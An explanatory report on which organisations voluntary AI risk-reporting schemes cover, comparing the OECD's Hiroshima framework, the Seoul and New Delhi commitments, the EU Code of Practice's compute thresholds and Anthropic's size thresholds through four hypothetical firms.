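# Which AI Firms Voluntary Reporting Frameworks Cover: Model Developers, Application Developers, Deployers and Specialised Firms

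## Voluntary reporting and the firms in an AI supply chain

A voluntary reporting framework is a published set of questions or commitments under which organisations choose to disclose how they manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A company that takes part publicly describes how it tests its systems, who can hold back a release and what it does when something goes wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum, runs one such framework for the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. It is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, the diplomatic effort behind it. At the framework's relaunch in May 2026, the OECD (2026) called it the only global framework of its kind for companies.

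Few organisations that use AI build all of it themselves. One firm labels data, another rents out computing power, another trains a model, another builds a product on that model, and a bank or a hospital uses the product. This is an AI supply chain, which many authors call a "value chain". *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that one organisation builds in-house, systems that call another firm's model through a programming interface (an API), and systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for a particular customer. The governments behind the Hiroshima framework started from the firm that trains the model. Firms further along the chain, and firms with a narrow model of their own, have had to work out whether the framework's questions also applied to them.

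### The Hiroshima process, 2023 to 2026

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), traces the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was spreading fast. The G7 then drew up a code of conduct with eleven actions, from testing for risks to labelling AI-made content. The European Commission (2023) published it on 30 October as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*.

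In a declaration at Trento in March 2024, G7 members committed to developing a way to find out who was following the Code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. It tested the draft on 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), these included start-ups, academic bodies and firms that audit AI for compliance, so organisations other than large model makers contributed to the framework from early on.

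Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025. The first 19 reports were published that April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. In its launch note, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, and asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September. The first results have begun to appear in a series of posts, starting with the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

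### How a report differs from a law, a certificate and a model card

A law binds everyone who fits its definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains, a company that develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name is a "provider". A firm can stay out of the Hiroshima framework, however, by not filling in the form. The G7 governments offered the Code as voluntary guidance while they worked out more lasting rules. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a separate set of voluntary recommendations, the OECD distinguishes government recommendations from legal liability but observes that lawmakers increasingly write such expectations into legal requirements.

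According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD then lists it on a public page, with a warning that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. An organisation can lose its place if it goes more than a year without a new report or acts inconsistently with what it reported. Since OECD staff do not verify the content, someone outside the OECD would probably have to alert them to such an inconsistency.

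A model card describes how a developer built one model, how well it performs and what risks it carries. Datasheets do the same for a dataset and system cards for a complete system. Bogen and colleagues place the Hiroshima report a level above all of these, as an overview of the institution. A company with dozens of models files one report. Of the first 24 reporters, 13 kept to company-wide practice, ten mixed it with material on specific models, and one wrote mostly about specific models. Few gave figures such as error rates, so a hospital that wants to know how often a particular product gets a drug name wrong will usually have to look elsewhere.

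### Model developers, application developers and deployers

The current form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, contains definitions of three roles:

- A model developer designs, builds and trains AI models, which includes choosing the training data. A model that can serve a wide range of tasks, and on which others can build many applications, is a foundation model or general-purpose model. A frontier developer is a model developer whose general-purpose models are among the most capable.
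- An application developer builds a product or service around a model, often one that another firm trained, and makes it available to the organisations that will use it.
- A deployer puts an application to use in a real setting and typically has day-to-day control of it.

One company can hold several of these roles. A firm that trains a model, sells a chat product built on it and has its own staff answer customers with that product holds all three. Respondents to the form therefore tick every role that fits, and can also tick "other". An organisation can also meet several of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, in which case it has to go through the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire, once for each. In the first Hiroshima round, Bogen and colleagues found eight reports written mainly from a developer's perspective, six from a deployer's, and ten that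 combined the two or took another perspective.

Many firms fine-tune a model, meaning they train somebody else's model a little further on their own data. The form's definition of a model developer leaves unclear whether these firms qualify. The OECD's due diligence guidance groups adapting an existing model with building one, which suggests they might.

The meaning of "deploy" differs between documents. In the OECD's due diligence guidance, it means making a system available for others to use, so the software vendor deploys the system and the hospital is a "user". In the AI Act, a deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, which is the hospital. The definition in the OECD's Hiroshima form is close to the AI Act's, so the hospital is a deployer under that form but a user under the due diligence guidance.

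The term "specialised firm" describes how narrow a firm's product or service is, not its role in the supply chain. A company that trains a protein-design model is both a specialised firm and a model developer, while one that sells a speech tool built on a model bought from another company is a specialised application developer. Firms that label training data for others or advise clients on AI rules are also specialised, but they don't fit well under the definitions of model developer, application developer or deployer. The due diligence guidance classes data labellers as suppliers of AI inputs, along with cloud companies and investors.

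### Four invented firms

Four hypothetical firms, A to D, illustrate how differently knowledge and control can be distributed. Firm A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an API. Firm B, which has 40 staff, uses A's model in a medical note-taking assistant that it sells. The assistant turns a recorded consultation into a draft note. Firm C is a hospital group whose doctors use B's assistant. Firm D trains a narrow model that proposes protein designs to laboratories, and has no dealings with the other three.

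The arrangement between A, B and C is ordinary. For example, Brown describes a company that develops a tool for finding lung cancer in X-rays and buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into the report.

| | A (general-purpose model) | B (note-taking assistant) | C (hospital group) | D (protein-design model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chose and filtered it | Knows what A publishes or discloses by contract | Knows what B passes on | Chose its own protein data |
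| Instructions to the model | Shapes general behaviour in training; sets terms of use | Writes the standing instructions behind every note | Picks templates and settings | Decides which design requests the tool accepts |
| Patient workflow | Has no view of it | Knows it second-hand, from customers | Decides who records, who checks and what enters the patient's file | Has none |
| Incidents | Hears of those that customers pass on | Receives complaints from all its hospitals | Sees the faulty note and the patient | Hears from laboratories |

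Suppose the assistant writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15. Only C knows whether a patient took the wrong dose. It can order its doctors to check every figure, but it cannot tell why the error occurred. If C shares the recording, B can tell whether the error came from the transcription or the drafting. B can also rewrite its instructions to the model, but it cannot retrain the model. If A released a new version the week before, only A knows in detail what changed, and A will not connect the change with a dosing error unless B reports one.

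Brown's argument about supply chains fits this case closely. Suppliers have to tell the organisations that use a system how they built it, and reports of problems have to get back to whoever can fix them. He adds that a small company selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that arises. A, B and C could each publish an accurate account of its own risk management and still leave out what the other two know about the dosing case.

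D's position is closer to A's, since it knows its training data and controls its model. Both would count as model developers. But D's model performs a single task, and its customers are scientists. Its worst incident might be a request to design a toxin, which has little in common with a badly drafted medical note.

### Four meanings of coverage

A framework can "cover" firms like B in four senses: eligibility (whether they may report), address (whether the text is written for them), applicable questions (which items make sense for them) and uptake (whether they have reported). A framework can cover such firms well in one sense and poorly in another, as B's position under version 1 of the Hiroshima framework shows.

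B is eligible to report if it is in the right country. Bogen and colleagues describe participation as open to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems, and the OECD definition they give of such systems is broad enough to cover almost any machine-learning product. However, an organisation must come from a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or from a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. B could therefore report if its office were in Lyon, but not if it were in Lagos. Nigeria was one of 13 countries whose organisations the study found were ineligible in January 2026, although their governments had joined the group of states that supports the process.

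The underlying text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, addresses developers in its title and opening lines. The opening lines offer guidance to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which covers A but not B. Bogen and colleagues read the Code more inclusively because the G7 named academia, civil society and the public sector among those that may endorse it. That reading is generous, since the list sorts organisations by sector, and a university or a ministry can train a model as well as use one. A later sentence supports their view better, as the G7 there asks organisations to apply the actions, where applicable, to every stage from design to use. The companion text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI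 System*, offers guidance to those "developing and using" such systems. The OECD has since widened its own invitation, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now welcomes developers, deployers and providers across the supply chain.

The applicable questions depend on what a firm does. Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* gave every respondent the same form, which asked about the sources of training data and about limiting access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. B could answer the questions on privacy, staff training and incidents, but it has no weights, so on that subject it could only write "not applicable" or point to A. No question dealt specifically with the standing instructions that B writes for A's model, which B knows better than anyone. Real firms had the same problem.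 TELUS Digital, a large Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable, explaining that it does not deploy advanced AI systems. In version 2.0, the OECD indicates which roles it recommends should answer each question.

Version 1 was therefore open to B but not written for it. Bogen and colleagues report that some specialised organisations that might have benefited from taking part saw the framework mainly as a forum for foundation model developers.

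Of the four, only uptake has to be counted. The first 24 reports came from a mix of organisations. The table that Bogen and colleagues append to their study lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft alongside a South Korean preparatory school and three organisations of fewer than ten people. However, 18 of the 24 had 250 or more employees, and three had between 50 and 249. None had between 10 and 49, the class that includes B, with its 40 staff, and none was a hospital group. With so few reports, an empty class may be partly chance, and the count does not show whether such firms had considered the form and decided against it or had never heard of it. Pledges for version 2.0 come from a wider range of organisations, including RATP, the operator of the Paris metro, but these are commitments to report rather than submitted reports.

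## The case for covering only the largest model developers

The first Hiroshima reports, published together, included one from OpenAI and one from a South Korean preparatory school. A competing view is that transparency schemes should concentrate on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models and leave out firms like B, C and D.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) makes this case, and its proposal would cover Anthropic itself. The company is concerned with catastrophes from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and from models that act autonomously in ways their makers did not intend. If B's assistant put a wrong dose in a patient's file, that would be serious for the patient but not a catastrophe of this kind. Anthropic would exempt smaller developers, whose models it considers a low risk to national security, to spare them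 the burden. Its later *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic judges these severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

If those are the harms that matter most, A is the firm best placed to address them. It can test its model before any outsider uses it, and it can retrain the model or hold it back. Delaney, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. During those weeks B and C have nothing to report, because they do not yet have the model. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose as a general rule that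 an organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act usefully, or substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. Their guidance is primarily for developers of large, state-of-the-art models.

Covering fewer firms also saves readers' time. Anthropic hopes that disclosure will help the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and ten reports on the same few risks are easier to compare than two hundred on a wide range of subjects. The 2026 framework would also have an independent evaluator examine each covered developer's models and review its risk report. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of such evaluators does not yet exist, so it makes sense to assign the few available to the largest developers first.

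Much of this case depends on which harms a framework is meant to address. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, A would test whether the model helps with biological weapons, but C would check doses, since C knows far more about its patients than A does. They also warn that their guidance does not include everything that applications in particular industries may need. The rule therefore supports starting with A only if one has already decided that catastrophic risk is the main concern.

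Anthropic was also proposing a law rather than a voluntary framework. An exemption protects a start-up from a legal duty, but a start-up can avoid the work of a voluntary report by not writing one. The argument about burden is therefore weaker for voluntary frameworks, unless customers or governments begin to expect a report from every serious firm.

Anyone who accepts the position still has to say which developers count as the largest. Governments and companies have tried four criteria: what a model can do, who signs, how much computing power went into training, and the size of the company.

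### Capability: the Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced online in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose AI at least as capable as "the most advanced models".

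Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do as a model approached that level. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

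The definition closely tracks the capabilities that cause concern, and it needs no updating when training methods change. But the commitments do not say who should measure capability, and the models that count as "the most advanced" change over time. Suppose developer A releases a model that matches the best in the world. Two years later the model may be well behind, and A could argue that the commitments no longer apply to it, although it is just as able to help someone make a weapon as it was at release.

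The list of 16 signatories also suggests that the governments did not apply the definition strictly. It includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Samsung Electronics, Inflection AI and the Emirati company G42, and it is doubtful that all 16 had a model equal to the best. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies could take part by signing, even if they had no frontier model. Those without one had little to do, because the promises applied only to models that met the definition.

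### Signatures: New Delhi and later pledges

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at a summit in February 2026, depended more openly on which companies agreed to join. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two pledges. Companies would publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their AI systems, to help researchers study the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

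The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 participants. Seven are large or well-known model developers from North America, and four are Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Soket and Gnani AI. Gnani works on voice technology and launched a speech recognition model at the same summit. By this report's definitions, it looks more like a specialised firm than a frontier developer, although the list has "frontier" in its title. The Indian government had reasons to include Gnani, since a scheme about under-served languages benefits from a company that works on Indian speech, but a test based on capability or computing power would probably have excluded it.

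The subject matter changed along with the membership. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the language pledge as a clear but nonbinding requirement on model providers. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control were discussed informally but left out of the official outcome. Inviting mostly large developers does not ensure that they will report on the dangers that justified singling them out.

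Two more pledges followed. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Other chief executives had met President Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026). In December several developers agreed to ten principles named after Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Microsoft among them, although it had not signed the White House commitment.

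These lists are short, but they don't match. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear on the original Seoul list, The Asia Group's New Delhi list, the White House list and the current list of full signatories to the EU's Code of Practice. A reader therefore could not follow the same dozen developers from one scheme to the next.

### Computing power: the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and they can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, largely determines which providers these rules cover. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as one multiplication.

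The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain two thresholds:

- Above 10²³ operations, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can also generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. This is roughly what a developer uses to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data.
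- Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission calls the lower threshold indicative. It chose compute because developers can estimate it easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure, but it admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A company whose model exceeds the lower threshold can still show that the model handles only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

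The Code has three chapters, and the thresholds determine which of them apply to a company. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Code therefore limits only its safety and security commitments to this small group, and a small provider can sign it without promising to test its models for biological weapons risks.

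The EU AI Act normally requires a model developer to give application developers documentation on what the model can do, what its limits are and how to integrate it. Supporters of covering only model developers can argue that application developers will therefore get what they need without having to publish anything themselves. However, deployers get no such document from the model developer, and the document does not include the application developer's instructions to the model.

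### Whether fine-tuning makes B a model provider

Suppose A trained its model with 5×10²⁵ operations. That is 500 times the lower threshold and five times the upper one, so A is a provider of a general-purpose model with presumed systemic risk. Suppose A now offers a fine-tuning service, which B uses to train the model further on old medical notes with 10²¹ operations.

Under the Commission's rule, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the modification must have used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of one of its two general compute thresholds.

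| Case | Threshold for the modifier | Compared with B's 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|
| B knows that A used 5×10²⁵ | 1.67×10²⁵ | about 16,700 times more |
| B does not know A's figure, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | about 3,300 times more |
| B uses a smaller general-purpose model with no systemic risk, and does not know the figure | 3.3×10²² | about 33 times more |

B does not become a model provider in any of these cases. It used one fifty-thousandth of A's compute. If a rented chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, B's fine-tuning costs roughly $1,700, and reaching a third of A's compute would cost roughly $29 million. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present. A firm whose modification did meet it would generally have duties as a model provider only for what it had changed.

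Under the substitute figures, a firm that spent 5×10²⁴ operations on modifying A's model would count as a provider if it could not find out A's compute, but not if A had told it. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could presumably correct this odd result in a particular case.

B still has duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, because it sells one, but it is not responsible for the model. The test measures how much training B did, but $1,700 of training might well change how the assistant handles numbers, which matters to the patient who should have had 15 milligrams.

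### Small firms on the EU's list

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories. It gives no reason for the difference, and notes that new signatures can take time to appear. At that time, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

Some of the largest developers, including Meta, are not on the list, and only eight of the original 16 Seoul companies have signed the whole Code. The other 13 signatories were not on the first Seoul list, and many of them are not well known. They include Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. The Commission does not publish their staff numbers or revenue, but several are clearly much smaller than Google.

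At the assumed chip prices, 10²³ operations cost about $170,000, which a start-up can afford. A small company can therefore have legal duties in the EU as the developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signs the Code, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. B faces a different decision over a Hiroshima report, because it has no legal duty that reporting would make easier to meet. The signatures are good evidence that model developers well below the frontier can take part in a scheme that separates basic documentation from the control of extreme risks. They are weak evidence about application developers, because only providers of general-purpose models can sign the Code.

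### Company size: Anthropic's thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic proposed defining frontier developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It suggested example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. It said these figures came from internal discussions and invited start-ups to comment on them. Companies above the thresholds would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a system card for each model, and lying about compliance would be illegal.

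As of June 2026, Anthropic proposes covering a developer only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold is five times the figure in the earlier example, and capital spending no longer counts.

Size is easy to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, and it gives some indication of who can afford a safety team, but it is a much weaker guide to danger. At the same assumed prices, renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add a good deal, but a company could probably train such a model while staying far below both financial thresholds, so it would meet the first test but not the second. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, its developer's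 small turnover would not reduce the harm.

Anthropic recognises part of the problem. It expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and suggests that a capability test might then make more sense. A fixed compute threshold and Seoul's relative definition err in opposite directions. More ordinary models cross 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper, while better training methods may allow a growing number of dangerous models to stay below it.

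People also disagree about which firms the 2026 thresholds would exempt. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with US state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the $500 million threshold. WIRED countered that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars, and that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach the threshold soon. If so, the threshold may be working as intended, since a start-up with that much money and a frontier model is no longer the kind of small firm the exemption was for. Anthropic itself is well above $500 million, but the thresholds exclude most of the firms that build products on its models.

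### Whether the thresholds miss D

Like A, D controls its own model. A customer who asked D for a toxin would raise the danger of biological weapons, which are on both of Anthropic's lists of catastrophic risks. On the reasoning alone, D has a fair claim to be among the first firms covered.

D falls outside all the numerical tests, since it is unlikely to earn $500 million from AI or to use 10²⁵ operations in training. More compute would not bring it under the EU rules, because its model proposes proteins and cannot produce language, images or video. The Commission gives two similar examples. A model that only forecasts weather falls outside the rules even if it is trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the lower threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is also outside them, although it generates text. The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations, but this power would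 not cover D because it applies to general-purpose models.

A defender could reply that general-purpose models are more dangerous because they can explain each step to someone with no training, while D's customers are scientists who already know how to work with proteins. This is plausible, but it depends on what D's model can do and how D checks its customers. Anthropic's 2026 framework also calls for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder, wherever the capability comes from. That would help against misuse of D's model, but it would not reveal how D decides which requests to refuse.

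It seems possible to close this gap without inviting every firm. A framework could keep its general threshold and add a much lower one for models that work with biological data. It would then cover the most dangerous developers, which is closer to the original argument than covering the largest.

### When the law already covers the largest developers

Another objection is that, even if A matters most, a voluntary report may not be the right tool for it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according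 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

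If A operates in all these places, much of its voluntary report will repeat what it must disclose anyway. Nobody requires B to publish a safety framework, so a hospital choosing between B and a competitor may have no public account to read other than a voluntary report. On this view, voluntary reporting is most useful for the firms that would be left out if frameworks covered only the largest developers.

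One reply is that voluntary commitments can go further than the law. The White House commitment of September 2026 includes independent audits, more than a year before Illinois will require them. The New Delhi pledges cover usage and language, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Delaney proposes a common standard for reporting the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, and developers could try out such a standard in voluntary reports.

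Another reply is that voluntary schemes cross borders. The first Seoul signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, a wider range than any state legislature can cover. The OECD also presents the Hiroshima framework as a common structure for use in different jurisdictions. But their reach is uneven. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign at Seoul, and the Hiroshima framework is closed to organisations from countries that don't meet its membership rules.

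Anthropic, one of the main advocates of concentrating on the largest developers, also no longer thinks that reporting is enough for them. In 2025 it wanted a law partly to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary. In 2026 Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures for the most powerful AI systems". The company now wants outside evaluators and a government with the power to act on what they find.

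The two replies are good reasons for A to keep reporting voluntarily, especially on matters the law doesn't cover or in countries where it doesn't apply, but they don't justify excluding B. A defender of excluding B has to argue instead that B's report would take up more of readers' time by making A's harder to find or compare. A public list that readers could filter by role would remove much of that difficulty.

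### The four firms under each test

The table assumes that A earns enough from AI to pass Anthropic's revenue test, and that B has fine-tuned A's model with 10²¹ operations.

| Test | A (general-purpose model) | B (note-taking assistant) | C (hospital group) | D (protein-design model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (Seoul) | In, for as long as its model keeps up with the best | Out: its product does one job | Out: it develops no frontier model | Out: its model is not general-purpose |
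| Signature (New Delhi) | In, if it agrees to sign | Only if the organisers make room for it | Only if the organisers make room for it | Possible, as with Gnani AI |
| Compute (EU Code) | In, for all three chapters | Out as a model provider, but has duties for its system | Out as a model provider; it is a deployer under the Act | Out, however much compute it uses |
| Size and compute (Anthropic, 2026) | In | Out on both counts | Out: it trains no model | Out, unless it grows enormously |

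A's place under the capability test is the least secure of its four places, because a competitor's release could change it overnight. C might well have a larger turnover than A, but it earns its money from treating patients, and Anthropic's revenue test counts only income from AI.

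## The case for one open form for every organisation

The tests based on capability, computing power and company size all leave out B, C and D. Version 1 of the Hiroshima framework had no such test, so any organisation in an eligible country could fill in the form. All respondents received the same questions and decided how much of their work to describe. Bogen and colleagues see an advantage in this, because with a more rigid form some firms might face questions that are irrelevant to them or that they could only answer misleadingly.

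### The version 1 form

The OECD divided 39 questions into seven sections.

| Section | Questions | One of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a model or system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects privacy and confidential data |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes what its systems can and cannot do |
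| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-made content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research it funds on bias, security or reliability |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How it supports public education about AI |

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, is yes-or-no. Respondents answer the others in free text. The total of 39 understates the work, because the OECD put several questions into some of the items. The item on information security contains eight, on matters ranging from model weights to employees who might leak secrets.

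The OECD set no page limit, and respondents could write about particular models, the whole company or both. One company could therefore describe its main model in depth while a competitor described only its committees and policies. Respondents could not skip questions, however, and the OECD may ask them for supporting information that it does not publish.

### Whom the Code addresses

The OECD based this form on a code that the G7 wrote for a narrower group, "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". Bogen and colleagues read the Code more inclusively, writing in a footnote that the G7's founding documents "explicitly include deployers and other actors in their eligibility language". Their evidence is the G7's list of sectors, which does not mention roles. An organisation could be in the public sector, for example, without developing any AI. Almost the same list appears in the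 Guiding Principles, where the G7 also addresses users of advanced systems and adds that the principles "should apply to all AI actors". The Code has the list but not this wider wording, so the list cannot be what extends eligibility to deployers.

The difference looks deliberate. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) write that the policy package G7 ministers endorsed in December 2023 includes guiding principles for all AI actors as well as for developers of advanced systems, and a code of conduct for developers only. In their main text, Bogen and colleagues describe the two documents in much the same way. The Code mentions deployers mostly as readers, since the G7 asks organisations to write transparency reports that deployers and users can understand. A few passages would also suit a deployer such as a hospital, including the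 request to use AI systems as intended and watch for problems after deployment.

So the footnote is right about the Guiding Principles, but its argument is weak for the Code, which is what organisations report on. A better defence of the open form is that the OECD could invite more organisations than the G7 had addressed, and did so by basing eligibility on country rather than role.

### What organisations asked for in the 2024 pilot

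Before opening the form, the OECD tried out a draft on 20 organisations. OECD staff summarised the results in the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the draft's broad coverage of AI governance and its close match with the Code. They also asked for changes:

- 14 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
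- 13 wanted freer formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, among them "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks".
- Six wanted a closer match with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul commitments.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about disclosing confidential information.

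None of these requests was for separate questions for deployers or small firms, although start-ups and compliance consultancies took part in the pilot. This is only weak support for a single form. The G7 kept the pilot answers confidential to encourage frankness, so outsiders cannot tell whether the start-ups wanted the same things as the large companies. Organisations that volunteer to test a draft are also likely to find it easier to complete than most organisations would.

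The participants wanted more freedom over layout, but they also wanted word limits and examples, which would make the content of answers more alike. The OECD seems to have given them more freedom than guidance. Many version 1 reports contain links, but there was no word limit, and the form contains no definitions. Participants had wanted an explanation of "unreasonable risks", but the OECD instead opened the final form by asking each organisation how it defines them. Some repetition also remains, with the phrase "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" appearing in three questions, each in a different section.

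### Interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporters

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), three academics in Japan, have made the fullest case for keeping the form open. Their paper, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, describes online interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report.

The researchers held the interviews in April and May 2025 and spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company. They usually spoke to the one or two people responsible for drafting the report, though for a few companies they reached only someone at the Japanese branch. The interviewees spoke as individuals, on the understanding that the researchers would not identify them. Some companies shared a session, and some interviews ran out of time before covering every question. On 3 June, the researchers presented their findings at a University of Tokyo meeting with government officials,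 other academics and most of the interviewees.

All seven Japanese companies that had reported by then took part in the interviews, as did four of the six American organisations: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. None of the six from other countries did. The researchers contacted the other eight organisations through the forms on their websites but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because nobody replied.

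The eight reporters missing from the study included Anthropic and all the small firms. According to the size classes listed by Bogen and colleagues, each of the 11 companies interviewed for the study had at least 250 employees. Five of the first 19 reporters were smaller than that, and three of those had fewer than ten people. The study is therefore good evidence of how the form worked for large companies, most of them Japanese. It is much weaker evidence about firms of B's size, and it could not include firms that had looked at the form and decided against it.

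The interviewees had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues group these into five audiences:

- International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, which some companies wanted to show that they follow emerging global norms.
- Governments and regulators, whose trust they wanted and whose rules they hoped to influence.
- Business customers and technical partners, who need detail for purchasing decisions and contracts.
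- The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.
- Their own employees.

Many interviewees valued the effect of reporting on their own organisation, even when they had written for outsiders, because departments had to work together and agree on who was responsible for what. The effort varied because some companies mainly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved.

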